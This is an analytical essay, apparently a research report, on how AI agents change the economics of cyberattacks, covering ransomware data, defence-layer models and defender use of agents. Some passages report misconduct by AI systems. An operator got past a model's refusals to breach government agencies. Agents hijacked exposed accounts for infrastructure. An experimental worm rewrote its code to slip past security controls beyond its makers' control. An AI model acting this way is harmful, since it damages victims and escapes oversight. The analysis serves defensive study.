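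The researchers tested whether a language model could do the reading on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company, starting with a search for passwords. A conventional search tool flagged just over 300 possible passwords, of which just under 70% were real. The model flagged over 600, of which more than 95% were real. Running the model cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model is worth the extra money if a password sells for more than 40 cents, assuming somebody removes the false results for free.

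Models also did better than the conventional tool in other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the documents, the conventional tool's count fell to 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, while the model's count changed by no more than 6% in any language. People who were safer because criminals' tools couldn't handle their language may lose that protection.

The next test required some understanding of the emails. The researchers sorted them by employee, gave each collection to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to describe everyone the employee was writing to. Without being told what to look for, the model correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. It had to combine several emails to do this, recognising from messages about groceries that one woman was his wife, and from other messages that he was secretly meeting a second woman.

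Searching all the emails this way would cost several thousand dollars. A total of $3,000, for example, would be $20 per employee, but if the affair were the only secret worth selling, the cost per success would be the full $3,000, not counting the cost of getting the emails. The Enron emails are also more than twenty years old, and people now send fewer passwords by email, so an attacker might find less at a modern company.

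### Falling AI prices

Carlini and colleagues expected lower prices to make such attacks profitable eventually. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which means it halves roughly every three months. At that rate, the $3,000 email search would cost about $230 after one year and $18 after two. Cairn's cost per success would fall from $50 to about $4 after one year and 30 cents after two.

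Attack costs may not follow this trend, because prices fall at different rates for different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research on the cost per success for maths problems, meaning the cost of getting a correct answer from a model. This cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of problems and 3.23-fold on a harder set. At the slower rate, Cairn's $50 would still be nearly $5 after two years. Nobody has published a comparable trend for attacks on live networks.

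Tokens are only part of the expense. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that they make up 20 to 25% of the variable cost of running AI. If tokens were 25% of an attacker's costs, $50 of tokens would come with $150 of other costs. A 13-fold fall in token prices would cut the total by 23%, from $200 to about $154. An attacker who skips the checks a company would require might save more.

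Some attackers will probably spend the savings on more capable attacks. Companies' AI bills have risen while token prices fell, partly because an agent uses roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a chatbot does for a reply. An attacker who used to spend $4 on each site could keep spending $4 and get a longer search or a stronger model. The cost per attempt would stay the same while the success rate rose or harder targets came within reach, so an analyst who tracked only spending would miss the change.

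For other attackers, costs could fall faster than market prices. The man in the OALABS case used AI access that he had stolen from other people. Better software around a model can also lower costs. Nexithon Technologies cites a study in which changing that software cut the cost per task by 41% with the same models. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji says attackers can use cheaper open models, though these may be harder to set up. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the leading models. Someone who already owns such a card pays for electricity instead of tokens.

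Defenders can raise the cost per success by making attacks fail more often. They have cheap AI too. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help fend off the agents that attacked it in July. If the price of an attempt fell 13-fold but the success rate also dropped from 8% to 0.8%, the cost per success would fall only from $50 to about $38. Even a break-in that costs 30 cents loses money if the attacker can sell the access for only 20 cents, and attackers could reduce their own gains by stealing so many card numbers that each one sells for less.

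## Running many attacks at once with few accomplices

At $50 per success, 1,000 break-ins cost $50,000 whether the attacker spreads them over ten years or runs them all in the same week. An attacker with agents can choose either schedule, but a small crew of people can manage only the slower one.

Training skilled attackers is slow and expensive. GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), a report by the US government's audit office, found that training and certifying one specialist to work inside other people's networks for US Cyber Command takes from one to nearly three years and costs $220,000 to $500,000. The Navy and the Air Force then require three years of service, enough for about one posting. The Army struggled to enforce a similar rule, and officers sometimes left soon after finishing a year-long course.

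An attacker can add another agent by starting another copy of the model. Every copy has the same abilities at the start, and because the developer has already paid for training, the attacker pays only while the copy runs. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against the Zero Energy range cost $168, so the cost of the cheapest of those military training places would cover about 1,300 runs. This comparison favors the agent because nobody was defending Zero Energy. But the agent can also work through the night, and the attacker can stop using it as soon as the job is done.

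### The weeks after a flaw becomes public

Extra labour for a few days is most useful to attackers just after a software flaw becomes public. Every organisation that runs the software is open to attack until it installs the fix, so the number of targets falls every day. Software flaws are now the most common way attackers get in, and they started 31% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*.

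Attackers have become faster at using new flaws. Google's researchers found that in 2018 exploitation began an average of 63 days after the fix. That average has since turned negative, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, so exploitation now tends to start before a fix exists. Meanwhile, the median time organisations needed to fully fix a flaw that attackers were known to be using rose from 32 to 43 days in a year, according to Verizon's report, cited by Hive Security (2026).

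Suppose 10,000 companies run a flawed product and half of them take longer than 43 days to fix it. A gang of ten people who each need a week per target can try about 60 companies in that time. An attacker with 2,000 agents that each need a day per target could try all 10,000 in five days. If companies install the fix at a steady rate, more than 90% would still be vulnerable on the fifth day. The attack would cost $40,000 at the Cairn campaign's rate of $4 per site, provided the attacker could get that much computing power at once. The gang would have to hire about 10,000 people to try every company in a week.

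Attackers who start late find less to attack. In the Verizon data that jcmunera (2026) describes, the chance of seeing a known flaw exploited again roughly halves by 30 days, halves again by 90 days, and halves once more at around nine months.

None of these figures measures how much AI has changed. An ordinary script can already try one exploit on thousands of addresses, so agents add most when targets differ or when someone has to work through the network after the break-in. Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation on slow patching more than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). The security company Rapid7 also found attackers speeding up existing methods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026).

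### Many attempts on one target

An attacker can also send many copies of an AI agent against the same target. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University points out that worms and networks of hijacked computers have long attacked on a huge scale, but they repeat one technique. Defences that stop one attempt will usually stop them all. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), he works out what would happen if AI made every attempt different.

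Suppose a target has n layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions. Each layer fails to stop an attack with probability p, and an attack has to get past all of them. The chance that at least one of N independent attacks succeeds is then

**L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ**

which is close to N × pⁿ when L is small. Doubling the number of attacks roughly doubles the risk, but every extra layer multiplies it by p, so a few layers can offset a very large number of attacks. In Lohn's example, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time leave five attackers with about one chance in a thousand between them. By the same formula, about 25 layers would hold a million attacks to that risk, and about 41 would hold a trillion.

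Small organisations have far fewer than 25 independent layers. Three layers of that quality let through 8% of single attacks, which is about the success rate of the Cairn campaign. Against 50 independent attempts, the same three layers would let at least one through 98% of the time. Five more layers would bring that risk below 6%, but Lohn notes that layers cost money and get in the way of people's work.

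The formula also describes the risk to a single target. An attacker who tries once to break into each of 1,200 companies with three layers of defense can expect to succeed at about 95 of them, without having to get into any company with 25 layers.

Some defences only need to delay an intruder until somebody notices. What matters then is λτ, the rate at which defenders detect intruders multiplied by the time it takes to beat a layer. The chance of beating all the layers unnoticed is

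**e^(−λτn)**

If attackers and defenders both become ten times as fast, this chance stays the same, although attackers can fit in more attempts. If only the attackers speed up, the defender needs many more layers. When λτ is 1, about 21 layers keep the risk from a million attacks to one in a thousand, but if attackers become twice as fast, it takes about 41. Defenders can raise λτ again by deliberately slowing actions down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky ones.

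Lohn's last case is an attacker who learns from failure. Once this attacker beats a layer, it stays beaten until the defender detects the attack and repairs the damage. Getting through all n layers takes an average of k failed attempts, where k = n(1 − p)/p. If each attempt has a probability d of detection, the chance of going unnoticed throughout is about

**(1 − d)ᵏ**

Lohn gives an example with 15 defensive layers that each take about 20 attempts to beat, where each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through is below 5%. Doubling the number of layers or the detection rate cuts that chance to roughly one in 100 million. But at a company where nobody reads the alerts, the chance of detection is zero, so an attacker who learns always gets through eventually, however many layers there are.

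### Copies that fail together

Agents running on the same model fall somewhere between Lohn's independent attackers and an old-fashioned worm. A model's output is partly random, so two copies may try different things, but they share the same knowledge and the same gaps.

An agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts will probably break into a given target within 50 tries, but only if the attempts are independent. If the model can instead always break into 5% of targets and never into the rest, 50 attempts on one target do no better than one. In both cases, an attacker who tries 1,000 targets once each can expect 50 break-ins. Consistent failure against the same targets therefore makes repeated attacks on a single target less effective, but it does little to reduce the average number of victims in a broad campaign.

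Using copies of the same agent can also make them easier to detect. If 100 agents use the same tools in the same way, a defender who recognises one can search for the other 99, and a security firm can send its customers a description of what to look for. Changing a stolen password after one attack also locks out every other attacker relying on it, a related effect that Lohn mentions but leaves out of his calculations. Using several models would make an attacker's agents less alike. The man in the OALABS case already used agents from two companies, though probably not for this reason.

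### A worm that supplies its own labour

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, but like other worms it could exploit only the flaws its makers had built it for, so patching them stopped it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm that contains an AI agent and works out a separate attack for each machine.

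The worm uses an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor. When it captures a machine with a suitable processor, it can run the model there, and copies on weaker machines send their queries to that machine. The worm uses its victims' computing power, so each further infection costs the attacker nothing. Neither people nor money now limits the number of operations, as they did in the earlier formula, min(H × s, B / c), but the worm can still run out of vulnerable machines or of processors to capture.

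The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated servers, office computers and internet-connected devices. In each of 15 seven-day runs, the worm operated without human help. On average, it gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper's higher figure of 73.8% matches the share of correctly identified flaws that led to control. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

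These runs also give some evidence that the copies' failures were partly shared. Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Copies sometimes got into machines where other copies had failed, so their failures were not identical, but they don't seem independent either. At 44% per attempt, five independent tries would open about 94% of machines, yet after a week the worm had failed to take control of 30%. Its growth slowed as the copies ran into the same difficult machines. About two-thirds of the failures came from badly formed attack code, and the worm had particular trouble with websites and Windows.

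The worm could also use flaws that became public after its model's training data ended. The researchers added three machines with such flaws, disclosed in April and May 2026, and let the worm read public information about the flaws. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An organisation that takes 43 days to install a fix would be exposed to such a worm for most of that time.

The test made spreading easier than it would be in a well-run company. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran security software. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of processors, so the worm didn't depend on the processors it captured. The researchers separately tested using captured processors to run the model, which worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

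The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, and it left consistent traces that a defender could look for. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would hide it, so a criminal's version might be harder to find. They expect faster hardware and better models to make such a worm spread faster.

The worm costs its operator nothing to run, but the operator loses control of it. It sometimes rewrote its own code to get around a machine's security controls, and its makers had no central computer they could switch off to stop it, so they relied on isolation to contain it. A gang that wants ransoms from a few rich companies may have little use for a program that could spread anywhere and attract several governments' attention. NotPetya, another worm from 2017, caused more than $10 billion of damage worldwide.

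### Accomplices as a source of exposure

Attackers who want control have usually needed an organisation, and organisations are hard to keep secret. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, Shapiro (2013) studies this problem in violent underground groups. Leaders need to know what members are doing and where the money goes, but every report, payment and message can help the authorities find them. If leaders cut communication to stay hidden, members may attack the wrong targets or waste the funds. Shapiro finds that some groups resemble miniature firms, with organisation charts and written disciplinary codes.

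People willing to join groups that carry out attacks tend to be undisciplined, so successful leaders end up keeping detailed records of pay, plans and spending, according to an article summarised by Boing Boing (2013). The capture of a leader can then bring down the whole group, but leaders accept this risk because working without records leads to chaotic and self-defeating attacks.

The ransomware gang Conti, whose internal chats leaked in 2022, had the same problem. Krebs on Security (2022), a security news site, reports that Conti had 62 employees in mid-July 2021 and 87 by the end of the month. Most earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. They worked staggered five-day weeks so that somebody was always on duty. One job was to check about every four hours whether the latest Windows security update could detect the gang's malware. A manager described the work as "not difficult, but monotonous".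 GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report, has since given agents much the same task.

Salaries were a small expense for Conti, which took in about $180 million in 2021. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) found a message in which one manager listed about 80 people at a total of $146,294 a month, or under $1.8 million a year. The people who broke into networks cost far more. Many were affiliates, partners who worked for a share of the ransom, and in the most common split that Gray and colleagues could trace, Conti kept 20% and the affiliate 80%. A gang that replaced affiliates with agents could keep most of that 80% and would have fewer people to trust.

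Conti also had trouble recruiting and keeping people. It advertised ordinary technical jobs, and its recruiters told some applicants that the work was security testing for big clients. Employees wondered why their pay came in cryptocurrency and why nobody would name the employer. According to Vulners, people who discovered the truth tended to leave, so the gang constantly had to train replacements and wrote good manuals for them. In August 2021 a disgruntled affiliate published Conti's training materials along with the addresses of some of its servers. Much as Shapiro would predict, the manuals the gang had written to keep control of its work became a way to expose it.

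People can also object to a target. One of Conti's main developers told a probable affiliate to leave a sports treatment centre alone because the gang had a policy against attacking healthcare. Conti still attacked Ireland's health service in May 2021. Scruples were therefore weak protection even before AI agents, though some employees do quit when they learn what they are working on, and a gang with no employees avoids that problem.

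The largest leak followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Conti declared support for the Russian government, but some members sided with Ukraine. A Ukrainian security researcher then published the gang's internal chats, including more than 168,000 messages from one server. The gang took some of its systems offline but had resumed normal operations by 9 March, according to Rapid7's *Conti Ransomware Group Internal Chats Leaked Over Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022).

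The damage to Conti's secrecy lasted longer. Gray and colleagues used the chats to trace $83.9 million in likely ransom payments to Conti and its predecessor, and found that salaries went to currency exchanges that check customers' identities. In May 2022 the US government offered $10 million for information about Conti's members. All seven people whom the United States and Britain sanctioned in February 2023 appear in the chats.

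A simple calculation shows how much the size of a group matters. If each member independently has a probability b of betraying the group in a given year, the chance that at least one of m members does so is

**1 − (1 − b)ᵐ**

If each member has a 2% chance of betraying the gang each year (b = 2%), a gang of 87 has an 83% chance of betrayal each year, and a gang of 5 has a 10% chance. These figures assume that members decide independently, but one event, such as a war, can turn several of them at once. The five who remain would know more about the operation than most of the 87 did, so a betrayal by one of them could do more harm.

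### Records, providers and open-weight models

Agents can also give an attacker away. An agent's log can preserve every instruction and result word for word, which is more than most informers could remember, and investigators have found such logs on servers that attackers left exposed. An attacker who deletes the logs can no longer check the agents' work, and GTG-1002's operators found such checks necessary. Attackers who use agents therefore still face Shapiro's trade-off between control and secrecy.

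An attacker who rents a model also sends every instruction through a company that can read it, refuse it, close the account and tell the police. The company can also share what it learns, as Anthropic did when it gave Verizon data on the attackers it had flagged, according to Passwork. Closing an account stops at once every agent that depends on it, whereas Conti kept going after an affiliate published its manuals. This check works only if the provider notices the attack, and some groups that Anthropic stopped had already broken into several organisations.

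Attackers can run open-weight models without an AI provider. The worm built by Guan and colleagues contacted no AI company, so no company could refuse its requests or cut it off. But an attacker who chooses an open-weight model for secrecy gives up some ability. Even the best open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, and a model small enough to run on a single processor, like the worm's, is weaker still.

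## What still limits attacks when operators are plentiful

Agents reduce the number of people an attacker needs for a break-in, but the attacker gains nothing from the break-in alone. A ransomware gang still has to persuade the victim to pay and then launder the money, and a spy agency has to make use of what it steals. If these later steps already limited attacks, a supply of cheap operators may change very little.

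Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found support for this objection in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. They searched more than 100 million posts and chat messages from underground forums for discussion of AI, and concluded that a lack of coding skill had not been limiting cybercrime. Most criminals already use scripts, website templates and exploits made by others, or pay for an attack as a service. Their businesses more often stall on "boring" work such as administration, customer service and cashing out (turning the proceeds into money they can safely spend).

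Until January 2026, AI mostly saved skilled forum members from having to look up error messages and copy code, while beginners got more use from ready-made scripts than from AI. Since then, large numbers of members have started using Claude for programming. Many announce a finished AI-assisted project and then complain that they can't make money from it. If writing code had been the main obstacle, more of these projects should have made money.

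The study leaves out organised crime groups and states. Many forum members make their money from fake social media accounts, advertising fraud and similar schemes that never required a skilled intruder. The researchers found almost no discussion of agents that run servers or cash out, and they think guides and services would have appeared by now if many people used agents this way. They accept that more established criminals may be doing so without discussing it. The results are therefore good evidence about everyday cybercrime, but weaker evidence about the tailored intrusions that used to require a skilled operator.

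### The scarcest input

A complementary input is something an attack needs besides operators, such as a way to turn stolen data into money. When an attack needs several inputs and none can stand in for another, the scarcest one sets the limit. For a ransomware gang whose victims all pay, a simple version is

**paid attacks = min(successful break-ins, ransoms the gang can collect)**

The hypothetical gang of ten made 8 successful break-ins a year by hand. At the same success rate, the 200 operations it can run with agents would produce 40. But if the gang can negotiate and launder only 15 ransoms a year, its paid attacks rise from 8 to 15, slightly less than double, while its break-ins rise fivefold. If it could collect only 8 ransoms a year, agents would not increase its paid attacks.

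The extra break-ins can still increase the gang's income, even when it can't collect more ransoms. With 40 victims to choose from and time for only 15, it can concentrate on the richest.

The objection also depends on the assumption that agents can supply only the hacking. Much of the "boring" work that Hughes and colleagues describe is labour too, and forum members who discussed agents in 2026 mostly used them for administration, maintenance and running fake accounts. Whether a complementary input still limits attacks depends on whether agents can also provide it.

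### Getting paid

Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80% of the cases it handled in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a ransom. The average payment was $1,025,278 and the median was $400,000. If about 20% of victims pay the average amount, attackers earn an average of roughly $205,000 per case before expenses.

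Attackers increasingly steal data and demand money to keep it private, without locking the victim's files. Victims have less reason to pay when their systems still work. They cannot confirm that the attacker has deleted the data, and paying rarely removes the duty to tell regulators. Leaked chats from one such gang, the Silent Ransom Group, identified several victims that had paid to keep their cases secret.

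Agents can do some of the work of extortion. Negotiation consists largely of writing messages, and Carlini and colleagues' test on the Enron emails showed that a model can find secrets worth threatening to publish. But agents can't make victims trust a criminal's promise. New gangs may find it even harder to earn that trust because they have no record of keeping their word. If an influx of new attackers cut the share of victims who pay from 20% to 10%, the average case would be worth half as much, and a gang would need twice as many cases to earn the same income.

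Laundering depends on people and institutions outside the gang. A money mule lets criminals pass stolen money through a bank account in the mule's own name. An agent can write the advertisement that recruits a mule, but it has no legal identity to open an account with. AI can help people fake an identity. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes North Korean operatives who use altered images and live video disguises to get remote jobs under false names. Banks and currency exchanges run their own checks, so the same methods may not work on them.

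Victims can lose a lot even when attackers collect little money. Murphy and Stone recount that the WannaCry worm caused more than $4 billion in losses, while its makers received only about $250,000 in ransom. Attackers who find that most break-ins don't pay may eventually stop, but every company they broke into before then has to repair the damage.

### Servers, accounts and computing power

Attackers also need infrastructure, including servers that send commands to hacked machines and receive stolen data. One server can be enough, but careful groups spend much more to stay hidden. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) reports that the Russian group Fancy Bear spent over $95,000 on infrastructure for its attacks around the 2016 US presidential election. At the Cairn campaign's cost per break-in, the same money would pay for about 1,900 break-ins.

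Agents have already found infrastructure for themselves without anyone having to rent a server. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used login details that other people had left exposed online. OpenAI (2026) reports that they used these to take over one account to relay their traffic and another to store data. They also used public websites for sharing text and capturing web requests.

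Some equipment is harder for an agent to acquire. Hughes and colleagues saw many more discussions in 2026 of phone farms, which are racks of real mobile phones, and of services that route traffic through home internet connections. Criminals use both to make automated accounts look like ordinary people, but somebody has to buy the phones and keep them running.

Attackers also need access to a capable model, and the evidence on how much safeguards restrict it is mixed. Forum members complained after 2024 that ways around the safeguards rarely worked for more than a week, and some sellers now cheat them with fake offers of cheap Claude access. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hold back large-scale crime. But CSIS describes one capable operator who breached nine Mexican government agencies with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Claude refused at first, but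 the live attack began within 40 minutes. Safeguards may deter people who want an easy income but only briefly delay someone set on one target.

Attackers can also steal computing power. In October 2026 an agent attacked OpenCode, an AI programming platform, for at least 48 hours. Forlini reports that the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, with some users losing up to $1,700. At the Cairn campaign's rate of $4 per site, $1,700 worth of tokens would cover more than 400 attempts.

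### People willing to attack

Cheap agents don't give anyone a motive to attack. Schneier argues, however, that when attacks required skill, the people able to carry them out were also less likely to want to. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know where to place explosives, but their years of training also teach them a professional code. Someone who gets the ability from a machine hasn't had that training. This argument fits criminal hackers less well, since many of them learned from other criminals.

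Fear of arrest is an obvious restraint, but agents may weaken it. Investigators often identify attackers by habits, such as reusing malware or working at particular hours. Murphy and Stone expect agents to hide many of these clues by writing new code for each attack and working around the clock, and they think more people will risk attacking as a result. However, attackers' logs increase the risk of being caught, and have exposed several operators.

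The security firm Check Point counted 42 ransomware groups that claimed their first victims in the third quarter of 2026 (Davison, 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*). Some may be experienced criminals under a new name, so the figure doesn't show how many people entered the business. But starting a group doesn't seem to take much. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* draws that conclusion from leaked chats of The Gentlemen, a gang whose victims rose from 40 in the last quarter of 2025 to 339 in the third quarter of 2026.

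Attackers can also run out of good targets. Coveware warns that several gangs are pursuing senior partners at large American law firms, using the biographies and phone numbers on the firms' websites to prepare tailored calls. It forecasts that most of the 100 largest firms will have been affected by the time the campaign winds down. After that, the gangs have to return to the same firms or move on to smaller ones, which hold fewer secrets. Under Herley's condition that an attack has to bring in more than it costs, cheap agents make more victims worth attacking, but they don't increase the number of rich ones.

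### What states need besides hackers

Most governments struggle to carry out effective cyberattacks, even with money and legal protection. Over 40 states had publicly set up military cyber commands by 2022, but only a few carry out the most significant operations, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted when presenting Max Smeets's book *No Shortcuts*. Smeets says a cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and considers people the most important.

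Smeets argues that a cyber operation needs many kinds of people. Operators and developers rely on testers, system administrators, and support staff who register accounts and buy equipment. Target specialists estimate the damage an attack might do to bystanders. Lawyers check the plans, linguists and regional experts interpret the information collected, and strategists decide the operation's purpose. A successful attack can still be pointless. Smeets notes that US Cyber Command might wipe an Iranian oil company's server without changing Iran's foreign policy.

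Much of this is office work that language models can do at least in part. GTG-1002's agents sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which analysts would otherwise have done. Smeets also quotes Rob Joyce, who led the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, as saying that "persistence and focus" get attackers into large networks without exploiting unknown flaws. Agents can be very persistent. Smeets's account therefore supports only part of the objection, because states do need far more than hackers, but many of the other things they need are also labour.

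Agents can't replace a person at the target site. The attackers who used the Stuxnet worm against Iran's nuclear programme relied on a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic. Agents also can't accept responsibility for an attack that might start a wider conflict, and they can't easily rehearse against equipment their operators don't have. Dan Geer, a security expert quoted by Smeets, thinks finding a flaw is easier than knowing what a tool will encounter inside the target and how to handle it.

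In *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026*, Connolly (2026) suggests that Iran and Russia would have used AI-run cyberattacks, rather than physical attacks on data centres, if AI-run attacks worked well in practice. Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates with drones in March 2026, and Russia has also physically attacked Ukrainian data centres. The inference is weak because a drone destroys the building and equipment, so the owner can't recover by restoring a backup, and a state at war already has drones. The same article describes cyberattacks on dozens of American water and energy facilities in the same quarter. Nobody has established who was responsible, but Iran is a leading suspect.

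### Ransomware numbers in 2026

If a shortage of labour had seriously limited attacks, they should have increased as agents spread. Check Point counts the organisations that ransomware groups name as victims on their websites. Its figures appear in *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025*, Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*, and the second- and third-quarter results already mentioned.

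| Quarter | Victims named | Active groups | Share of victims named by the ten largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,592 | 85 | 56% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2,416 | Unknown | Unknown |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2,122 | More than 70 | 71% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,139 | 91 | 58% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 49% |

The number of victims rose 78% in a year to a record. The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the same quarter, also a record (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

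The growth in 2026 came from smaller groups. Multiplying the totals by the shares in the table gives about 1,500 victims named by the ten largest groups in the first quarter and 1,390 in the third. The other groups' combined count rose from about 615 to 1,440. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the number of groups rose by 38% and the number of victims per group by 29%. One would expect this pattern if agents let small crews do what used to take a large gang. But police action against big gangs can also produce it by scattering their members into new groups, and Check Point reported such scattering in 2025.

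The timing gives little support to either side. The number of victims more than doubled from 977 in the first quarter of 2024 to 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026, but much of that rise came before agents could run long intrusions. The count also swings widely, jumping 52% in the last quarter of 2025 and falling in the next, so one record quarter can't show that agents caused the increase.

The count of named victims also depends on what criminals choose to publish. Gangs name victims to pressure them, so those who pay quickly may never appear. If the share who pay early fell from 30% to 20%, the number of named victims would rise by about 14% with no increase in attacks. This probably doesn't explain the latest record, because Coveware saw payment rates rise slightly in that quarter. Insurance claims can include victims who paid quietly, so a matching rise in claims would be stronger evidence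 that attacks had increased, although claims leave out uninsured companies.

Other measures have similar problems. CSIS cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled" adversaries rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. That number would rise even if the same criminals made the same attacks but began using AI. CSIS also reports that attackers now start scanning for a newly announced flaw within minutes, but simple scripts can do that. The time between the release of a fix and the first exploitation had also been shrinking for years before agents could write exploits.

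The way attackers get in supports the objection better. In a 2026 survey by Sophos, 79% of ransomware attacks began with an identity-based approach, such as using a stolen login, so most gangs didn't need an expert to write an exploit to get in. They still needed someone to work through the network afterwards, and Aur0ra gave that job to its agents.

### Signs that labour had been scarce

Prices could show which input is scarce better than the number of attacks does, because people who supply a scarce input can demand a large share of the income. Conti's programmers earned modest salaries, while the affiliates who broke into networks usually kept 80% of the ransom. This suggests that Hughes and colleagues are right about coding, but that people able and willing to carry out an intrusion were scarce. Part of the 80% presumably paid for the risk of arrest, so it doesn't measure the value of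 skill alone.

The profit per case supports the same conclusion. Rough figures from the Cairn campaign put the cost of a skilled person's time at most at about $16,560 per successful attack, compared with the $205,000 that Coveware's figures imply for an average case. The two figures describe different kinds of victim, and a ransomware attack on a large company surely takes more work than breaking into an online shop. But if attacks were anywhere near that profitable, something other than their cost was stopping gangs from carrying out more of them. Either a shortage of trustworthy skilled people or a shortage of ways to launder the money would explain this.

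If labour had been the limit and agents are removing it, several things should follow:

- Affiliates' share of ransoms should fall as gangs learn to manage without them.
- Money launderers and sellers of convincing accounts should be able to charge more, because more attackers would be competing for their services.
- Attacks should grow fastest against the small companies and rarely used software that experts used to ignore.

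If laundering was always the limit, stolen logins and access to hacked networks should pile up unsold and get cheaper, while the number of paid ransoms hardly changes.

Scattered early observations hint at the first pattern, though none of them measures how many attacks a shortage of operators prevented. Forum members report falling prices for software work and less freelance work, while phone farms have become more prominent. The Silent Ransom Group had largely given up encrypting victims' files, a step that Coveware describes as costly and labour-intensive. A gang with labour to spare would have had less reason to drop that step.

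### Defenders with agents of their own

Even if a shortage of labour did hold attackers back, defenders can also use agents to search their own software for flaws before attackers do. CSIS reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious unknown flaws and could turn flaws into working exploits 72.4% of the time. Anthropic limited access to a group of companies under Project Glasswing, which gave them a chance to fix flaws first. Murphy and Stone note that Google and Meta have both used models to write fixes for flaws that automated testing had uncovered.

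Whether this favours attackers or defenders may depend on how much work both sides do. Murphy and Stone draw on a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra effort on both sides helps the attacker when the total is low and the defender when it is high. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds a share a of them, and the defender independently finds a share d and fixes those. The attacker can then use

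**N × a × (1 − d)**

flaws. If a program has 100 flaws and both sides find 10% of them, the attacker has 9 to use. At 50% each, the attacker has 25. At 99% each, only 1 is left, because the defender has fixed nearly everything there was to find.

The strongest case for defence includes several other advantages. A software company can search its code for flaws before release, when attackers can't yet use them, and one fix can protect every customer. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who runs it first can fix most of what the attacker would have found. Defenders also decide what to install on their network and can watch everything that happens there, so an intruder can't achieve anything without doing something they could detect. Murphy and Stone expect that defenders will eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders, and that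 they will ship fewer flaws per line of new code.

But customers are protected only after they install the fix. If i is the share of fixes that a company installs in time, the attacker can use

**N × a × (1 − d × i)**

of the flaws. The table compares a company that installs every fix promptly with one that installs half of them, again for 100 flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the company installs every fix | Usable flaws if it installs half |
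|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

The two companies start out about equally exposed. As both sides' agents improve, the first becomes much safer and the second becomes about five times as exposed. The model leaves out new flaws, which come with every new feature and sometimes with the fixes, but its main result matches Murphy and Stone's argument about slow companies.

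### Why fixes stay uninstalled

Software makers already produce fixes quickly. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, found that makers met its deadline for a fix, normally 90 days, for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. Many attacks succeed long after a fix is released because customers haven't installed it.

The American credit bureau Equifax shows how this happens at a large company with a security staff. On 6 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The US government alerted Equifax, which began installing the fix at once and finished within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in on 13 May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and took records on about 148 million Americans.

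Equifax had relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automatic updates and a complete inventory, but the company hadn't finished either. An agent could plausibly have found the forgotten application by reading logs and network traffic, but acting on the audit was still up to Equifax's executives.

Other delays come from outside the company. After researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in widely used encryption software in 2014, makers of industrial controllers and other equipment had to rebuild and test their own products before customers could update. Some makers had gone out of business, so their products were never fixed. Smeets cites an average of 150 days for makers to fix flaws in industrial control systems, compared with just over a month for medium-severity flaws in web applications. Owners may then wait longer to install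 the update, since it can stop a factory or a hospital system from working.

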